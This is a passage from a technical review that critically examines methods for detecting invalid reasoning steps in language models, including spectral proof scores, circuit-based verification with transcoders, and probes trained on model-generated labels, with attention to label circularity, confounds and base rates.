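Noël also tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 ordinary-language solutions to MATH problems, of which 53 were valid. The best measure was the Fiedler value at layer 14, with a d of 0.78, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.71. The best measure for Lean proofs had been HFER, so someone who carried over that choice would have used the wrong one.

The detector was right on 77.1% of the solutions. Calling all of them invalid would have been right on 76.6%, or about one solution fewer. On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, the detector's accuracy was 68.4%, against 50% by chance. There is probably some signal, since the p-value of 0.00038 rises only to about 0.03 when multiplied by the 80 combinations of measure and layer available in this model.

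Noël attributes the drop from the Lean results to the looser form of ordinary language. Authorship could also explain it. If the model wrote all 227 solutions, as the low share of valid ones suggests, the detector could no longer benefit from differences between human and model writing.

### Correcting the labels with the detector

When the detector passed a proof that Lean had rejected, Noël inspected the proof and often concluded that Lean was wrong. The paper uses "Platonic validity" to mean that a proof's logic is sound whether or not Lean accepts it. For each model, Noël relabeled between 33 and 51 rejected proofs as valid, and the headline results use these new labels.

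The procedure is circular because the detector's own verdicts determine which labels are reviewed. The detector's score rises whenever a rejected proof that it passed is relabelled as valid, and the score cannot fall, because the rejected proofs that the detector flagged keep their labels.

Relabelling proofs to match a classifier's output can greatly inflate its accuracy, even if the classifier detects nothing. If coin tosses label half of the accepted proofs and half of the rejected ones as valid, those labels match Lean's on 77 of the 154 accepted proofs and 150 of the 300 rejected ones, an accuracy of 50%. If the other 150 rejected proofs are then relabelled as valid because of the coin tosses, accuracy rises to 377 of the 454 proofs, or 83%. Noël relabelled far fewer proofs and did so after inspecting them, so the actual inflation must be much smaller.

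On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector with a tuned threshold was 94.1% accurate on the new labels, which mark as valid 39 proofs that Lean rejected. If the detector classified all 39 as valid, they would count as errors under Lean's original labels, and its accuracy would fall to roughly 85.5%. Calling every proof invalid is right 57.5% of the time on the new labels and 66.1% on the original ones, so the detector's advantage over this baseline would shrink from about 37 points to 19. A threshold tuned on the original labels might recover some of that loss.

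Noël marks no results table as using the original labels and does not state which labels the tables for the two stricter protocols use, but the figures in those tables suggest Lean's. Nested cross-validation gave 85.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, almost exactly the estimate above. Noël attributes the gap between this and the headline figure to calibrating the threshold. But in the last protocol, accuracy was at most 86.8% even on the proofs used to tune the threshold, where calibration should not lower it. Moving the threshold by 20% in either direction also lowered the headline accuracy by less than five points. If the stricter protocols did use Lean's labels, much of the drop from about 95% to 85% comes from the labels rather than stricter testing.

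The new labels also reduce the confound with authorship only slightly. A detector that classified every human proof as valid and every model proof as invalid would misclassify only the 39 relabelled proofs, giving it an accuracy of 91.4%. The spectral detector's accuracy is not much higher, at 94.1%.

### The case against Lean's verdict

Noël has a good reason to distrust the original labels, because Lean may reject a sound proof over a time limit, a missing import or a mismatch between software versions. Noël's workshop version of the paper presents the spectral score partly as a way around such rejections. A detector of logical validity should classify these proofs as valid, so grading it against Lean's results would understate its performance.

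One of Noël's examples is the theorem that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The proof is a single command, "norm_num", which tells Lean to do the arithmetic automatically. Lean ran out of time and rejected the proof, but the detector passed it. The theorem is true and the command is a sensible way to prove it. But it is an odd example of detecting coherent reasoning, because the written proof has no steps to fit together, and the same command could be written after a false equation.

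The paper reports that a manual audit of 51 proofs confirmed the distinction between sound logic and acceptance by Lean, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The audit is therefore evidence that Lean's labels contain errors. But kappa measures only how consistent the judgements were, so it doesn't show how many of the relabelled proofs were sound.

Noël also points out that several models passed many of the same rejected proofs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' results were independent. All the models were given the same texts, and a surface feature such as brevity could affect them all in the same way.

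The audit's main weakness is that it seems to cover only rejected proofs that the detector passed. Suppose the detector passes 40 of the 300 rejected proofs and reviewers find 26 of them (65%) sound. If reviewers would also find 65% of the other 260 sound, the detector's verdict doesn't help identify mistaken rejections. If they would find only 5% sound, the verdict is very informative. The audit would give the same result in both cases.

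A blind audit could settle this. Reviewers would judge a shuffled set of proofs without knowing who wrote them, whether Lean accepted them or how the detector scored them. The set would include proofs that Lean rejected and the detector passed, proofs that Lean accepted and the detector flagged, and a sample of the proofs that both rejected. Almost all of the proofs that Lean accepted and the detector flagged would be detector errors, since Lean rarely accepts an invalid proof.

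Without such an audit, it is too easy to explain each disagreement in the detector's favour. Noël suggests that a valid proof with a high HFER may be difficult for the model, and that the model may be "confidently wrong" about an invalid proof with a low HFER. On this reading, HFER measures the model's confidence. A low score on a rejected proof could then mean either that Lean was wrong to reject it or that the model was wrong to be confident in it, and a user could not tell which from the score.

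Adding the missing imports, allowing more time and rerunning Lean on all 300 rejected proofs would resolve many technical failures more simply than human review. Authorship would still be a confound, but researchers could remove it by using valid proofs written by models. Such proofs are no longer scarce. Noël cites a system that solves 99.2% of MiniF2F. Comparing accepted and rejected proofs of the same theorems by the same model would test the detector on hundreds of examples, without using the detector's own verdicts to choose the labels.

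## Circuit-based verification of single steps

Noël's score applies to a whole proof, but someone repairing an argument needs to know which step is wrong. Zhao and colleagues, who found that Chain-of-Embedding did little better than chance on most of their single steps, built Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) to find the wrong steps. CRV is supervised, since it trains a classifier on steps already marked right or wrong. The classifier takes as input a summary of how parts of the model influenced one another, rather than the hidden states that an ordinary probe uses.

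### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The feed-forward sublayer (MLP) in each layer is hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. CRV replaces it with a transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied to tracing circuits. A transcoder is a wider network trained to reproduce the sublayer's output from the same input while using few of its own units at a time. In Zhao and colleagues' version, each layer has 131,072 units, called features, and only the 128 most active are used for each token. This sparsity often makes it possible to tell what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.

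Each feature has a reading direction and a writing direction. The further the sublayer's input lies along the reading direction, the more active the feature is. The feature then adds its writing direction, multiplied by its activation, to the token's hidden state. For two features at the same token, the direct influence of the earlier one on the later one is

contribution = activation × (writing direction of the earlier feature · reading direction of the later one)

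Suppose the later feature reads along (0.5, 2). An earlier feature with activation 3 that writes along (1, 0) contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Another earlier feature, with activation 1, writes along (0, 1) and contributes 1 × 2 = 2, which is more even though it is less active. A feature can also influence features at other tokens through attention, and the method holds the attention weights fixed when it computes these contributions.

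An attribution graph collects these contributions for one piece of text. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and each link's weight is one of the contributions. Transcoders are imperfect, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold the difference between a sublayer's real output and the transcoder's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the replacement model with error nodes reproduces the original exactly on a fixed text. CRV then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and links that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

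Zhao and colleagues build the graph at the last token of a step. The model uses that token's hidden state to predict the next token, so the graph for a step ending in "7 × 14 = 98" traces how the model predicts what comes after 98. It includes the calculation of 98 only as far as that calculation affects this prediction.

### From a graph to a verdict

The classifier needs a list of fixed length, so CRV reduces each graph to three groups of measurements:

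- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the prediction.
- Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are, and how many are active in each layer.
- Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as its density (the number of links divided by the number possible) and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

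A gradient-boosted classifier turns this list into a score. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the mistakes that remain after the earlier ones. Logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, had a slightly higher AUROC on two of the three tasks. But the choice of classifier can matter: on Boolean expressions, a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, reached an AUROC of only 0.62, while the other two classifiers reached 0.76.

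The graph's shape seems to add little, although Zhao and colleagues call the measurements a "structural fingerprint". On arithmetic, leaving out the topological statistics lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the global statistics lowered it to 0.90 and leaving out the node statistics lowered it to 0.88. Two of the global statistics, the top probability and the entropy, don't require a graph.

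### The labels behind the classifier

Existing datasets such as PRM800K could not be used to train CRV, because the method needs the model's internal state as the model writes each step. Zhao and colleagues therefore labelled the steps in Llama 3.1 8B's own solutions to three sets of problems: Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. They also tested Chain-of-Embedding on these problems.

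For the first two tasks, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value still equalled that of the original. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also judged each step, and the researchers kept only steps on which it agreed with the program. For GSM8K, the larger model was the only judge. The researchers report reviewing many of its labels by hand, but they give agreement figures only for the first two tasks. On about 700 steps from those tasks, people agreed with each other 87.3% of the time and with the larger model 84.1% of the time. Most disagreements concerned steps after a first mistake, so the researchers deleted everything after the first incorrect step of each solution.

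This deletion would leave only the first step of the pen trace. No step in the data follows validly from a false one, so the tests can't show whether a detector is detecting local validity or truth.

The dataset's totals suggest that many steps labelled incorrect in GSM8K are correct. Llama answered 1,000 of the 1,319 test problems correctly (75.82%). After the deletion, each solution has at most one step labelled incorrect, yet the dataset contains about 577 such steps. Even if all 319 solutions with wrong answers contain one, about 258 must come from solutions with correct answers. That is about a quarter of those solutions, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench solutions came from other models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On GSM8K, CRV may therefore have partly learned to predict which steps the larger model labels incorrect,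 even when they are valid.

The Boolean and arithmetic data seem to have the opposite problem. With 10,000 expressions at each of the three harder levels, the reported accuracies imply about 3,900 wrong Boolean answers, but only about 250 incorrect steps remain in the Boolean dataset. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that requiring agreement probably removed ambiguous errors more often than correct steps. The remaining errors are likely to be the clearest and perhaps the easiest to detect.

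### Results on the three tasks

The table gives AUROCs for detecting incorrect steps. The best competing method for Boolean expressions is a score based on the model's output probabilities, and for the other two tasks it is energy.

| Task | CRV | Best rival | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

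CRV kept its lead on arithmetic when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, so differences in expression length can't explain all of that lead. The Boolean figure is less certain because a fifth of the data contains only about 50 incorrect steps, which gives a standard error of about 0.04.

On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, CRV easily beat the linear probe, but a stronger probe might have come closer. The probe did best on layer 0, where the hidden states are the tokens' initial vectors and the model has not yet done any computation. Averaged over a step, these vectors contain little more than which words the step uses. The best competing methods are not trained at all, so part of CRV's lead over them may come from being trained on labels.

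Text length could explain much of the GSM8K result. One of CRV's measurements is the total number of active features before pruning. Each token can contribute at most 4,096 features, 128 in each of 32 layers. The totals that Zhao and colleagues plot for GSM8K run from about 0.5 to 2 million. At 4,096 features per token, that is roughly 120 to 490 tokens, about the length of a problem and a partial solution. The measurement is therefore probably close to a count of the tokens so far. It separates correct from incorrect steps with a d of 0.86, the largest of the five effects that Zhao and colleagues show. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73, slightly above the full classifier's 0.70.

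Length may predict errors because longer problems tend to be harder, and because deleting later steps makes every incorrect step the last in its solution. None of the competing methods used length or position. Training the same classifier on length and position alone would be a useful control and require little compute.

Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step under test. On GSM8K, this gave an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.702 when the graph was built after the step. A classifier can't find a flaw in a step that hasn't been written, so on GSM8K it may only be predicting where errors are likely. On the other tasks, building the graph after the step raised the AUROC, from 0.69 to 0.76 on Boolean expressions and from 0.86 to 0.92 on arithmetic, but even on arithmetic most of the signal was present before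 the step.

### When errors are rare

The usefulness of CRV's flags depends on how common errors are, which AUROC does not reflect. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps in the dataset are wrong, so 100,000 such steps would include about 200 errors. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of errors, CRV would flag 190 of them, along with 79.2% of the 99,800 correct steps, or about 79,000. Only about one in 417 flagged steps would be wrong, hardly better than the one in 500 expected from picking steps at random.

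| Task | Incorrect steps | Correct steps flagged at 95% recall | Real errors among alarms | Real errors among random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 79.2% | 1 in 417 | 1 in 500 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 37.1% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 83 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 79.6% | 1 in 13 | 1 in 15 |

A short formula gives the same result:

odds of an error after an alarm = odds before × (share of errors flagged / share of correct steps flagged)

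For Boolean steps the factor is 0.95/0.79, or 1.2, so an alarm at this threshold would raise the odds of an error by only a fifth, although real Boolean errors are probably more common than in the filtered data.

If a user accepts missing more than 5% of errors, a larger share of CRV's alarms flag real errors. Averaged over all levels of recall, that share is 28.9% on arithmetic, about 24 times the error rate among random steps. On GSM8K the average is 14.3%, about twice the random rate, and on Boolean expressions it is still below 1%. CRV could therefore help someone choose which arithmetic steps to check first, but it could not certify that a Boolean solution is free of errors.

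### Transfer between tasks

If CRV transfers between tasks, it could be trained on arithmetic, which a program can check, and then used on problems that nobody can check. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on each task and applying it unchanged to the other two. The table shows the percentage of correct steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of errors. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would flag 95% of correct steps.

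| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 79 | 73 | 96 |
| Arithmetic | 88 | 37 | 94 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 92 | 80 |

Some of the signal carries over between Boolean and arithmetic expressions, which have a similar layout. The classifier trained on Boolean steps had an AUROC of 0.70 on arithmetic, below the 0.76 that energy scored without training. Almost nothing carries over to or from GSM8K. The Boolean classifier scored 0.44 on GSM8K, and the GSM8K classifier scored 0.46 on Boolean expressions, both slightly worse than chance.

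Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. If so, CRV needs labelled steps from every new task, which are missing in the hard version of the problem. Without labels, a user also could not tell whether a classifier trained on another task was ranking steps moderately well, as the Boolean classifier did on arithmetic, or slightly worse than chance, as it did on GSM8K.

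The failure to transfer might come from the decision trees' fixed thresholds. A count of 500,000 active features may be high for an arithmetic expression but low for a word problem. Rescaling each measurement to have the same average and spread in every task would correct this without labels. If transfer then improved, the patterns of error would be less task-specific than they seem.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in *CodeCircuit*, which applied the same approach to lines of code written by a 2-billion-parameter model and labelled by GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.80 in Python, 0.68 in Java and 0.72 in C++ when they trained and tested on the same language, but only 0.53 to 0.62 when they tested on a different one. They call this robust generalisation because it beats a simple confidence score for the target language. The programming problems were the same in all three languages,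 so changing the syntax was enough to remove much of the signal.

### Two corrected mistakes

To test whether the patterns cause errors, Zhao and colleagues changed single features while the model was writing. In the first of the two cases they show, both in arithmetic, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

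In the second case, −(5 + 4 × 9), the model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

These cases show that a single feature can change which operation the model writes next, but they are weaker evidence of why the model made the mistakes. A multiplication feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so setting it to zero makes the word "multiply" less likely regardless of why the model chose it. In the first case, addition was the only other operation left in the expression, so almost anything that stopped the multiplication could have produced the right step. The researchers also knew the right answer when they decided to suppress one feature and strengthen the other.

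Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no success rate or comparison with random features. That comparison matters because random vectors corrected almost a third of the answers in Sahoo and colleagues' steering test. A fuller test would apply one fixed rule to many flagged steps, and also to correct steps to measure how often it introduces errors. For example, suppressing multiplication after the sum in 7 × (5 + 9) could create an error. Similarly, He and colleagues demonstrate in detail how they correct code on only one program, a binary search.

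The interventions also don't test most of what the classifier uses. They change one feature with a known meaning, whereas CRV's measurements are mainly counts, averages and descriptions of the graph's shape. Nobody has shown, for example, that changing a graph's density would make a step right or wrong.

### How far the graph represents the model

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CRV depends on the quality of the transcoders, and later work suggests that the features transcoders learn can vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of different widths more than once on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. At roughly the width used for CRV, only about 13% of features closely matched one from another training run. Those that did mostly corresponded to single units of the original sublayer. Retraining the transcoders could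 therefore produce quite different graphs for the same step.

CRV's summary measurements may be more stable than the individual features. When Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data, the AUROCs changed by less than 0.02 on every task. But this is a milder test than training new transcoders from scratch.

Another limitation is that these graphs hold attention weights fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that such graphs don't account for a feature's effect on where the model attends. Suppose a word problem gives the prices of a pen and a book, and the model uses the book's price when it should use the pen's. The graph can show that the book's price influenced the output, but not why the model attended to it.

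Attention heads left out of a circuit can matter more for a model's errors than for its correct answers. A circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to explain the model's behaviour on a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits that several published methods had found in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97% to 99% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Adding omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14% to 75%. CRV builds a new graph for every step, so it may lose less, but its pruning could still remove whatever caused a particular mistake.

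Zhao and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model and do not know whether the patterns hold for larger models or other designs. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end processors. CRV must also build a separate graph for each step, so it requires orders of magnitude more computation than the methods it outperformed. They present it as a scientific instrument, not a practical verifier.

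## Probes trained on labels that models produce

CRV took its GSM8K labels from a larger language model, because no one had marked those steps by hand. Other studies have labelled their whole training set this way. Labelling tens of thousands of steps with a model is inexpensive, but that model is usually given the correct answer. A method can therefore depend on ground-truth labels even when it appears not to use them.

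### Grading the answers inside a trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one trace can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each trace at paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk to predict whether the chunk's answer was correct. A linear probe was enough for many models and datasets.

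The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7 across six models and four datasets. The best figure, above 0.9 on AIME competition problems, comes from only 104 chunks from 25 problems. The probes were also fairly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers they gave a probability of 0.8 were right. The average gap between the probes' probability and the share of right answers was between 0.01 and 0.14.

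The table shows how well probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model transferred between datasets, in AUROC. KnowLogic consists of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The rankings carried over well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, the calibration gap grew to between 0.25 and 0.31, so a threshold chosen on easier problems could give misleading results there.

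Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model early on MATH. When they stopped at the first answer with a probability above 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% without early stopping, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 reduced tokens by 19% without lowering accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to five points less accurate for the same number of tokens. They compared the probe with no other stopping rule. A stronger baseline would be to stop when the model gives the same answer twice in a row, which requires no hidden states.

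Every training label in this study depends on a reference answer. Gemini only extracted the model's answers and matched them to the reference. The labels also apply to answers, not individual steps. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, also train on final answers and describe right answers with flawed reasoning as rare. The ProcessBench figures support this for grade-school problems but not for olympiad ones.

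### How ReProbe gets its step labels

The usual tool for grading individual steps is a process reward model (PRM), a separate language model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Some PRMs learn from human labels, such as PRM800K, and others from labels produced by sampling. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step by whether continuations from it reach the reference answer. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) replaces the PRM with a small probe on the frozen model that writes the solution.

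Ni and colleagues took 10,800 problems from the PRM800K training set and had Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each, with every step on its own line. A judge model then read the problem, the reference answer and the steps, and wrote an assessment. A second prompt turned the assessment into a list of ones and zeros. In one version the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and in another, which they call self-supervised, Qwen3-8B judged its own steps.

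The self-supervised probe of Ni and colleagues is not label-free, because the published prompts give the judge the reference answer in both versions, so each step label depends on a trusted answer to the problem. Ni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training needs neither human labels nor verifiable final answers. MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an account by one of the universities involved, similarly mentions no external verifier or human-annotated data. Ni and colleagues compare two judges, but they don't compare the same judge with and without the reference answer, which matters most for the hard version of the problem. The reference answer may not be necessary, since *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains PRMs from a judge's probabilities, without step labels or final answers.

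It is also unclear which property the labels describe. The judge's instructions are to check whether each step is logically correct and relevant, and then to report errors that would prevent the student from reaching the correct solution. In the pen trace, the incorrect step 3 × 12 = 38 did not prevent the student from reaching it, because a later error cancelled the first, so a judge that followed the prompt literally could pass that step.

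### What the probe reads

Ni and colleagues built two kinds of probe. One takes as input each token's attention to the five tokens before it and the model's raw scores for the most likely next tokens. The other uses the hidden states of all layers. Both compress each token's inputs to a 512-dimensional vector, pass these vectors through one transformer layer, average the results over the step and convert the average into a probability. Averaging after the transformer layer rather than before may matter. A linear probe trained on individual tokens did worse, scoring 0.46 against 0.58 on the measure below.

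The paper says the probe has under 10 million parameters, making it up to 810 times smaller than the PRMs. This may hold only for the attention version. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so mapping all of them directly to 512 numbers would take about 75 million weights, unless the probe combines the layers first. Either way, the probe is far smaller than a PRM. It is also faster, scoring 500 MATH solutions in 13 or 14 seconds, while the two strongest PRMs took 34 and 37.

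### Finding wrong steps

Ni and colleagues tested the probes on Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, planning problems (trips, meetings and calendars), and general-knowledge and science questions. All the training problems were mathematical. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over all levels of recall. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of all steps that are wrong, which is about half in planning. The ReProbe rows are for the hidden-state version.

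| Score | Mathematics | Planning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the step's text | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Best PRM overall | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| ReProbe, labelled by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ReProbe, labelled by Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Both ReProbes nearly match the best PRM on mathematics and beat it elsewhere. The planning result is the strongest evidence of transfer. The general-knowledge result is weaker evidence, because the researchers used some labelled questions from both of those datasets to choose which version of the probe to keep. Another PRM also averaged 0.45 on general knowledge, close to ReProbe's best score.

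The comparison gives ReProbe an advantage because it was trained on solutions from the same model it was tested on, in the same one-line format, while the PRMs were trained on other models' solutions. A fairer control would be a text-reading model fine-tuned on the same 32,000 labelled solutions. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from reading internal states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness did about as well as a probe given the same opening tokens.

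Training a probe on the model's own output seems to matter. *Circe* (2026) tested two hidden-state classifiers, one trained on answers supplied with a dataset and the other on labels built automatically from Wikipedia. Their AUROCs were only 0.46 to 0.58 on answers that the model had generated. The first classifier failed even when those answers were to questions from its training set.

There is some evidence that ReProbe provides information that a PRM doesn't. Combining the two scores raised the result on GSM8K from 0.61 to 0.67 for one PRM and from 0.70 to 0.71 for the other. The extra information could still be about Qwen3-8B's usual behavior rather than about validity.

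Results on other models were mixed. On Phi-4, the probe's overall average was 0.448, behind two PRMs at 0.474 and 0.453. Ni and colleagues also tested models in their native thinking mode, treating each sentence as a step. The probe narrowly led on Qwen3-1.7B (0.45 against 0.43) and trailed on Qwen3-32B (0.59 against 0.61). On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.54, while the best PRM scored 0.93.

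### Choosing better answers

A user may care more about getting a right answer than about finding the wrong steps. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write five or ten solutions to each problem, scored each solution by its worst step and kept the one with the highest score. An earlier version of the paper, *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), includes two simple baselines that the later version leaves out. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight datasets.

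| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution | 59.8 |
| Best PRM | 61.5 |
| Fewest steps | 61.9 |
| Highest probability | 62.7 |
| ReProbe, four versions | 61.9–62.8 |

Picking the solution with the highest probability, which needs no training, did as well as the best ReProbe. The later paper says it excluded such scores because they were poor at finding wrong steps, which is true but was a bad guide to how well they choose answers. Much of the gain came from trip planning, where accuracy rose from 8.1% to 20.6% when picking the solution with the highest probability and to 23.4% when picking the one with the fewest steps. The model's shorter trip plans were apparently better, and selecting by either measure benefits from this without any check of the reasoning. A perfect choice would have averaged about 76%, far above all the methods.

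Question difficulty may explain part of the gap between the two tests, since recognising it helps only when steps from different problems are pooled.

The gains were larger in beam search, where the probe's scores guide the solution as the model writes it. The model kept five partial solutions, wrote five possible next steps for each, and continued from the five that scored best. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 67.6% for single solutions, 70.7% and 71.6% with the two PRMs tested, and between 70.0% and 76.6% with the four ReProbes. With the best ReProbe, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 95.6% on the university-level proofs of ProofNet but fell from 92.4% to 86.8% on MATH. Ni and colleagues did not test the model's own probabilities as a score here either, so a simple score might again have done as well.

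### Which mistakes a probe copies

Probes trained on an 8-billion-parameter model's own labels worked about as well as probes trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1. The model's own labels were slightly better for finding wrong steps (0.60 against 0.58 with hidden states, 0.56 against 0.55 with attention). In beam search, they were better with attention and worse with hidden states. The smaller model's labels may have worked as well because errors in training labels don't always harm the probe.

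Suppose the teacher marks a valid step as wrong with probability a and passes an invalid step with probability b, and that these mistakes are otherwise random. For steps with a given hidden state,

P(marked valid) = b + (1 − a − b) × P(valid)

Suppose a model labels steps with random errors, marking a fraction a = 0.1 of valid steps "invalid" and a fraction b = 0.3 of invalid steps "valid". A step that is 90% likely to be valid then gets a "valid" label 84% of the time, and a step that is 20% likely to be valid gets one 42% of the time, so their order is preserved. As long as a + b is below 1, a probe trained on enough of these labels will rank steps as well as one trained on perfect labels, though it will need more examples and its probabilities will be inaccurate.

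This fails when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the probe can also detect. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 steps, 100 of them invalid, and its only mistakes are labelling 40 of the invalid steps as valid. If the 40 are a random sample of the invalid steps, the probe can still learn to rank all 100 below the valid steps. If they are all of one recognisable kind, such as proofs that skip a case, the probe will learn to classify such steps as valid. The table assumes that the hidden states contain everything the probe needs.

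| The 40 invalid steps that the teacher passes | AUROC against the truth | AUROC against the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All of one kind | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The teacher labels about 96% of the steps correctly in both rows, so we can't tell from its accuracy which case we are in. If the test labels also come from this teacher, the flawed probe gets the better score.

DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps for ReProbe, which should have favoured the probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels. The probe trained on the model's own labels still did slightly better, which is good evidence that ReProbe's results don't depend on copying DeepSeek-R1's quirks. It is weaker evidence that the results don't depend on labelling errors both models make. Both labelled steps using the same kind of prompt, which included the reference answer, and they could easily share a tendency to accept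 bad steps in solutions that end correctly.

The researchers also checked DeepSeek-R1 against human labels. It agreed with 95% of about 17,000 labels from PRM800K, and with 87% to 99% of the labels the researchers made themselves for about 1,000 steps in other datasets. Agreement was lowest on ProofNet, where about 82% of Qwen3-8B's steps count as correct, so marking every step correct would score almost as well. A validity probe would also be most useful for proofs, because a final answer is little help in judging a proof.

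Self-labelling is also risky because a misconception that leads a model to write a bad step may later lead it to approve that step, and its hidden states may show no sign of a problem either time. A probe would copy this kind of systematic mistake. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), which trains probes on another model's judgements, acknowledges that its labels reflect the judge model's reasoning, which may be biased.

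Artem Shelmanov, one of ReProbe's authors, told MBZUAI that the probe transfers well because it is based on confidence, which is more or less universal across domains. This is plausible, but the simple confidence scores in the first table did much worse, so the trained probe must either measure confidence better or detect something else as well. If Shelmanov is right, the probe will miss confident mistakes. Reference answers help keep some of these mistakes from being labelled as correct in the training data, because a wrong final answer is evidence to the judge that the reasoning contains an error. I suspect self-labelling worked largely because of these reference answers, which wouldn't be available for problems nobody can answer.

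### Reasoning that is never written out

A judge cannot read the steps of a model that reasons without writing them down. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, study Huginn-3.5B, which passes its hidden states through the same block of layers 32 times before producing output. They treat the result of each pass as an unwritten thought. Because a single thought isn't obviously correct or incorrect on its own, they count a whole sequence of thoughts as correct if it leads to the right answer.

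Du and colleagues ran the model several times on each problem from different random starting states, and trained a classifier on the thoughts to predict whether the answer was right. The classifier's AUROC was 0.987 on SVAMP (a set of simple arithmetic word problems), 0.88 on GSM8K, 0.81 on programming problems and 0.67 on CommonsenseQA. But using the classifier to choose among 20 runs raised accuracy on SVAMP only from 51.7% to 53.8%.

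The contrast arises because the model's answers to a given problem rarely vary. Du and colleagues report that, in a version with 16 passes, all the sampled answers were right for 437 of the 1,000 SVAMP problems and all were wrong for 427. Only 136 problems had both right and wrong answers. A score that gave 1 to every run in the first group, 0 to every run in the second and 0.5 to every run in the third would have an AUROC of 0.99 if half the runs in the third group were right, even though it used nothing about the individual run. The figure of 0.987 therefore does not show that the classifier can tell a good run from a bad one on the same problem.

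The classifier's choice among runs is better evidence. With 16 passes, it raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.0%, out of a possible 57.3%. If these figures come from the same runs, a random choice was right on about 66 of the 136 mixed problems, and the classifier's choice was right on 123. This gain can't come from recognising hard problems. When Du and colleagues used either Chain-of-Embedding score to choose among 32 passes, accuracy was no better than with a single run.

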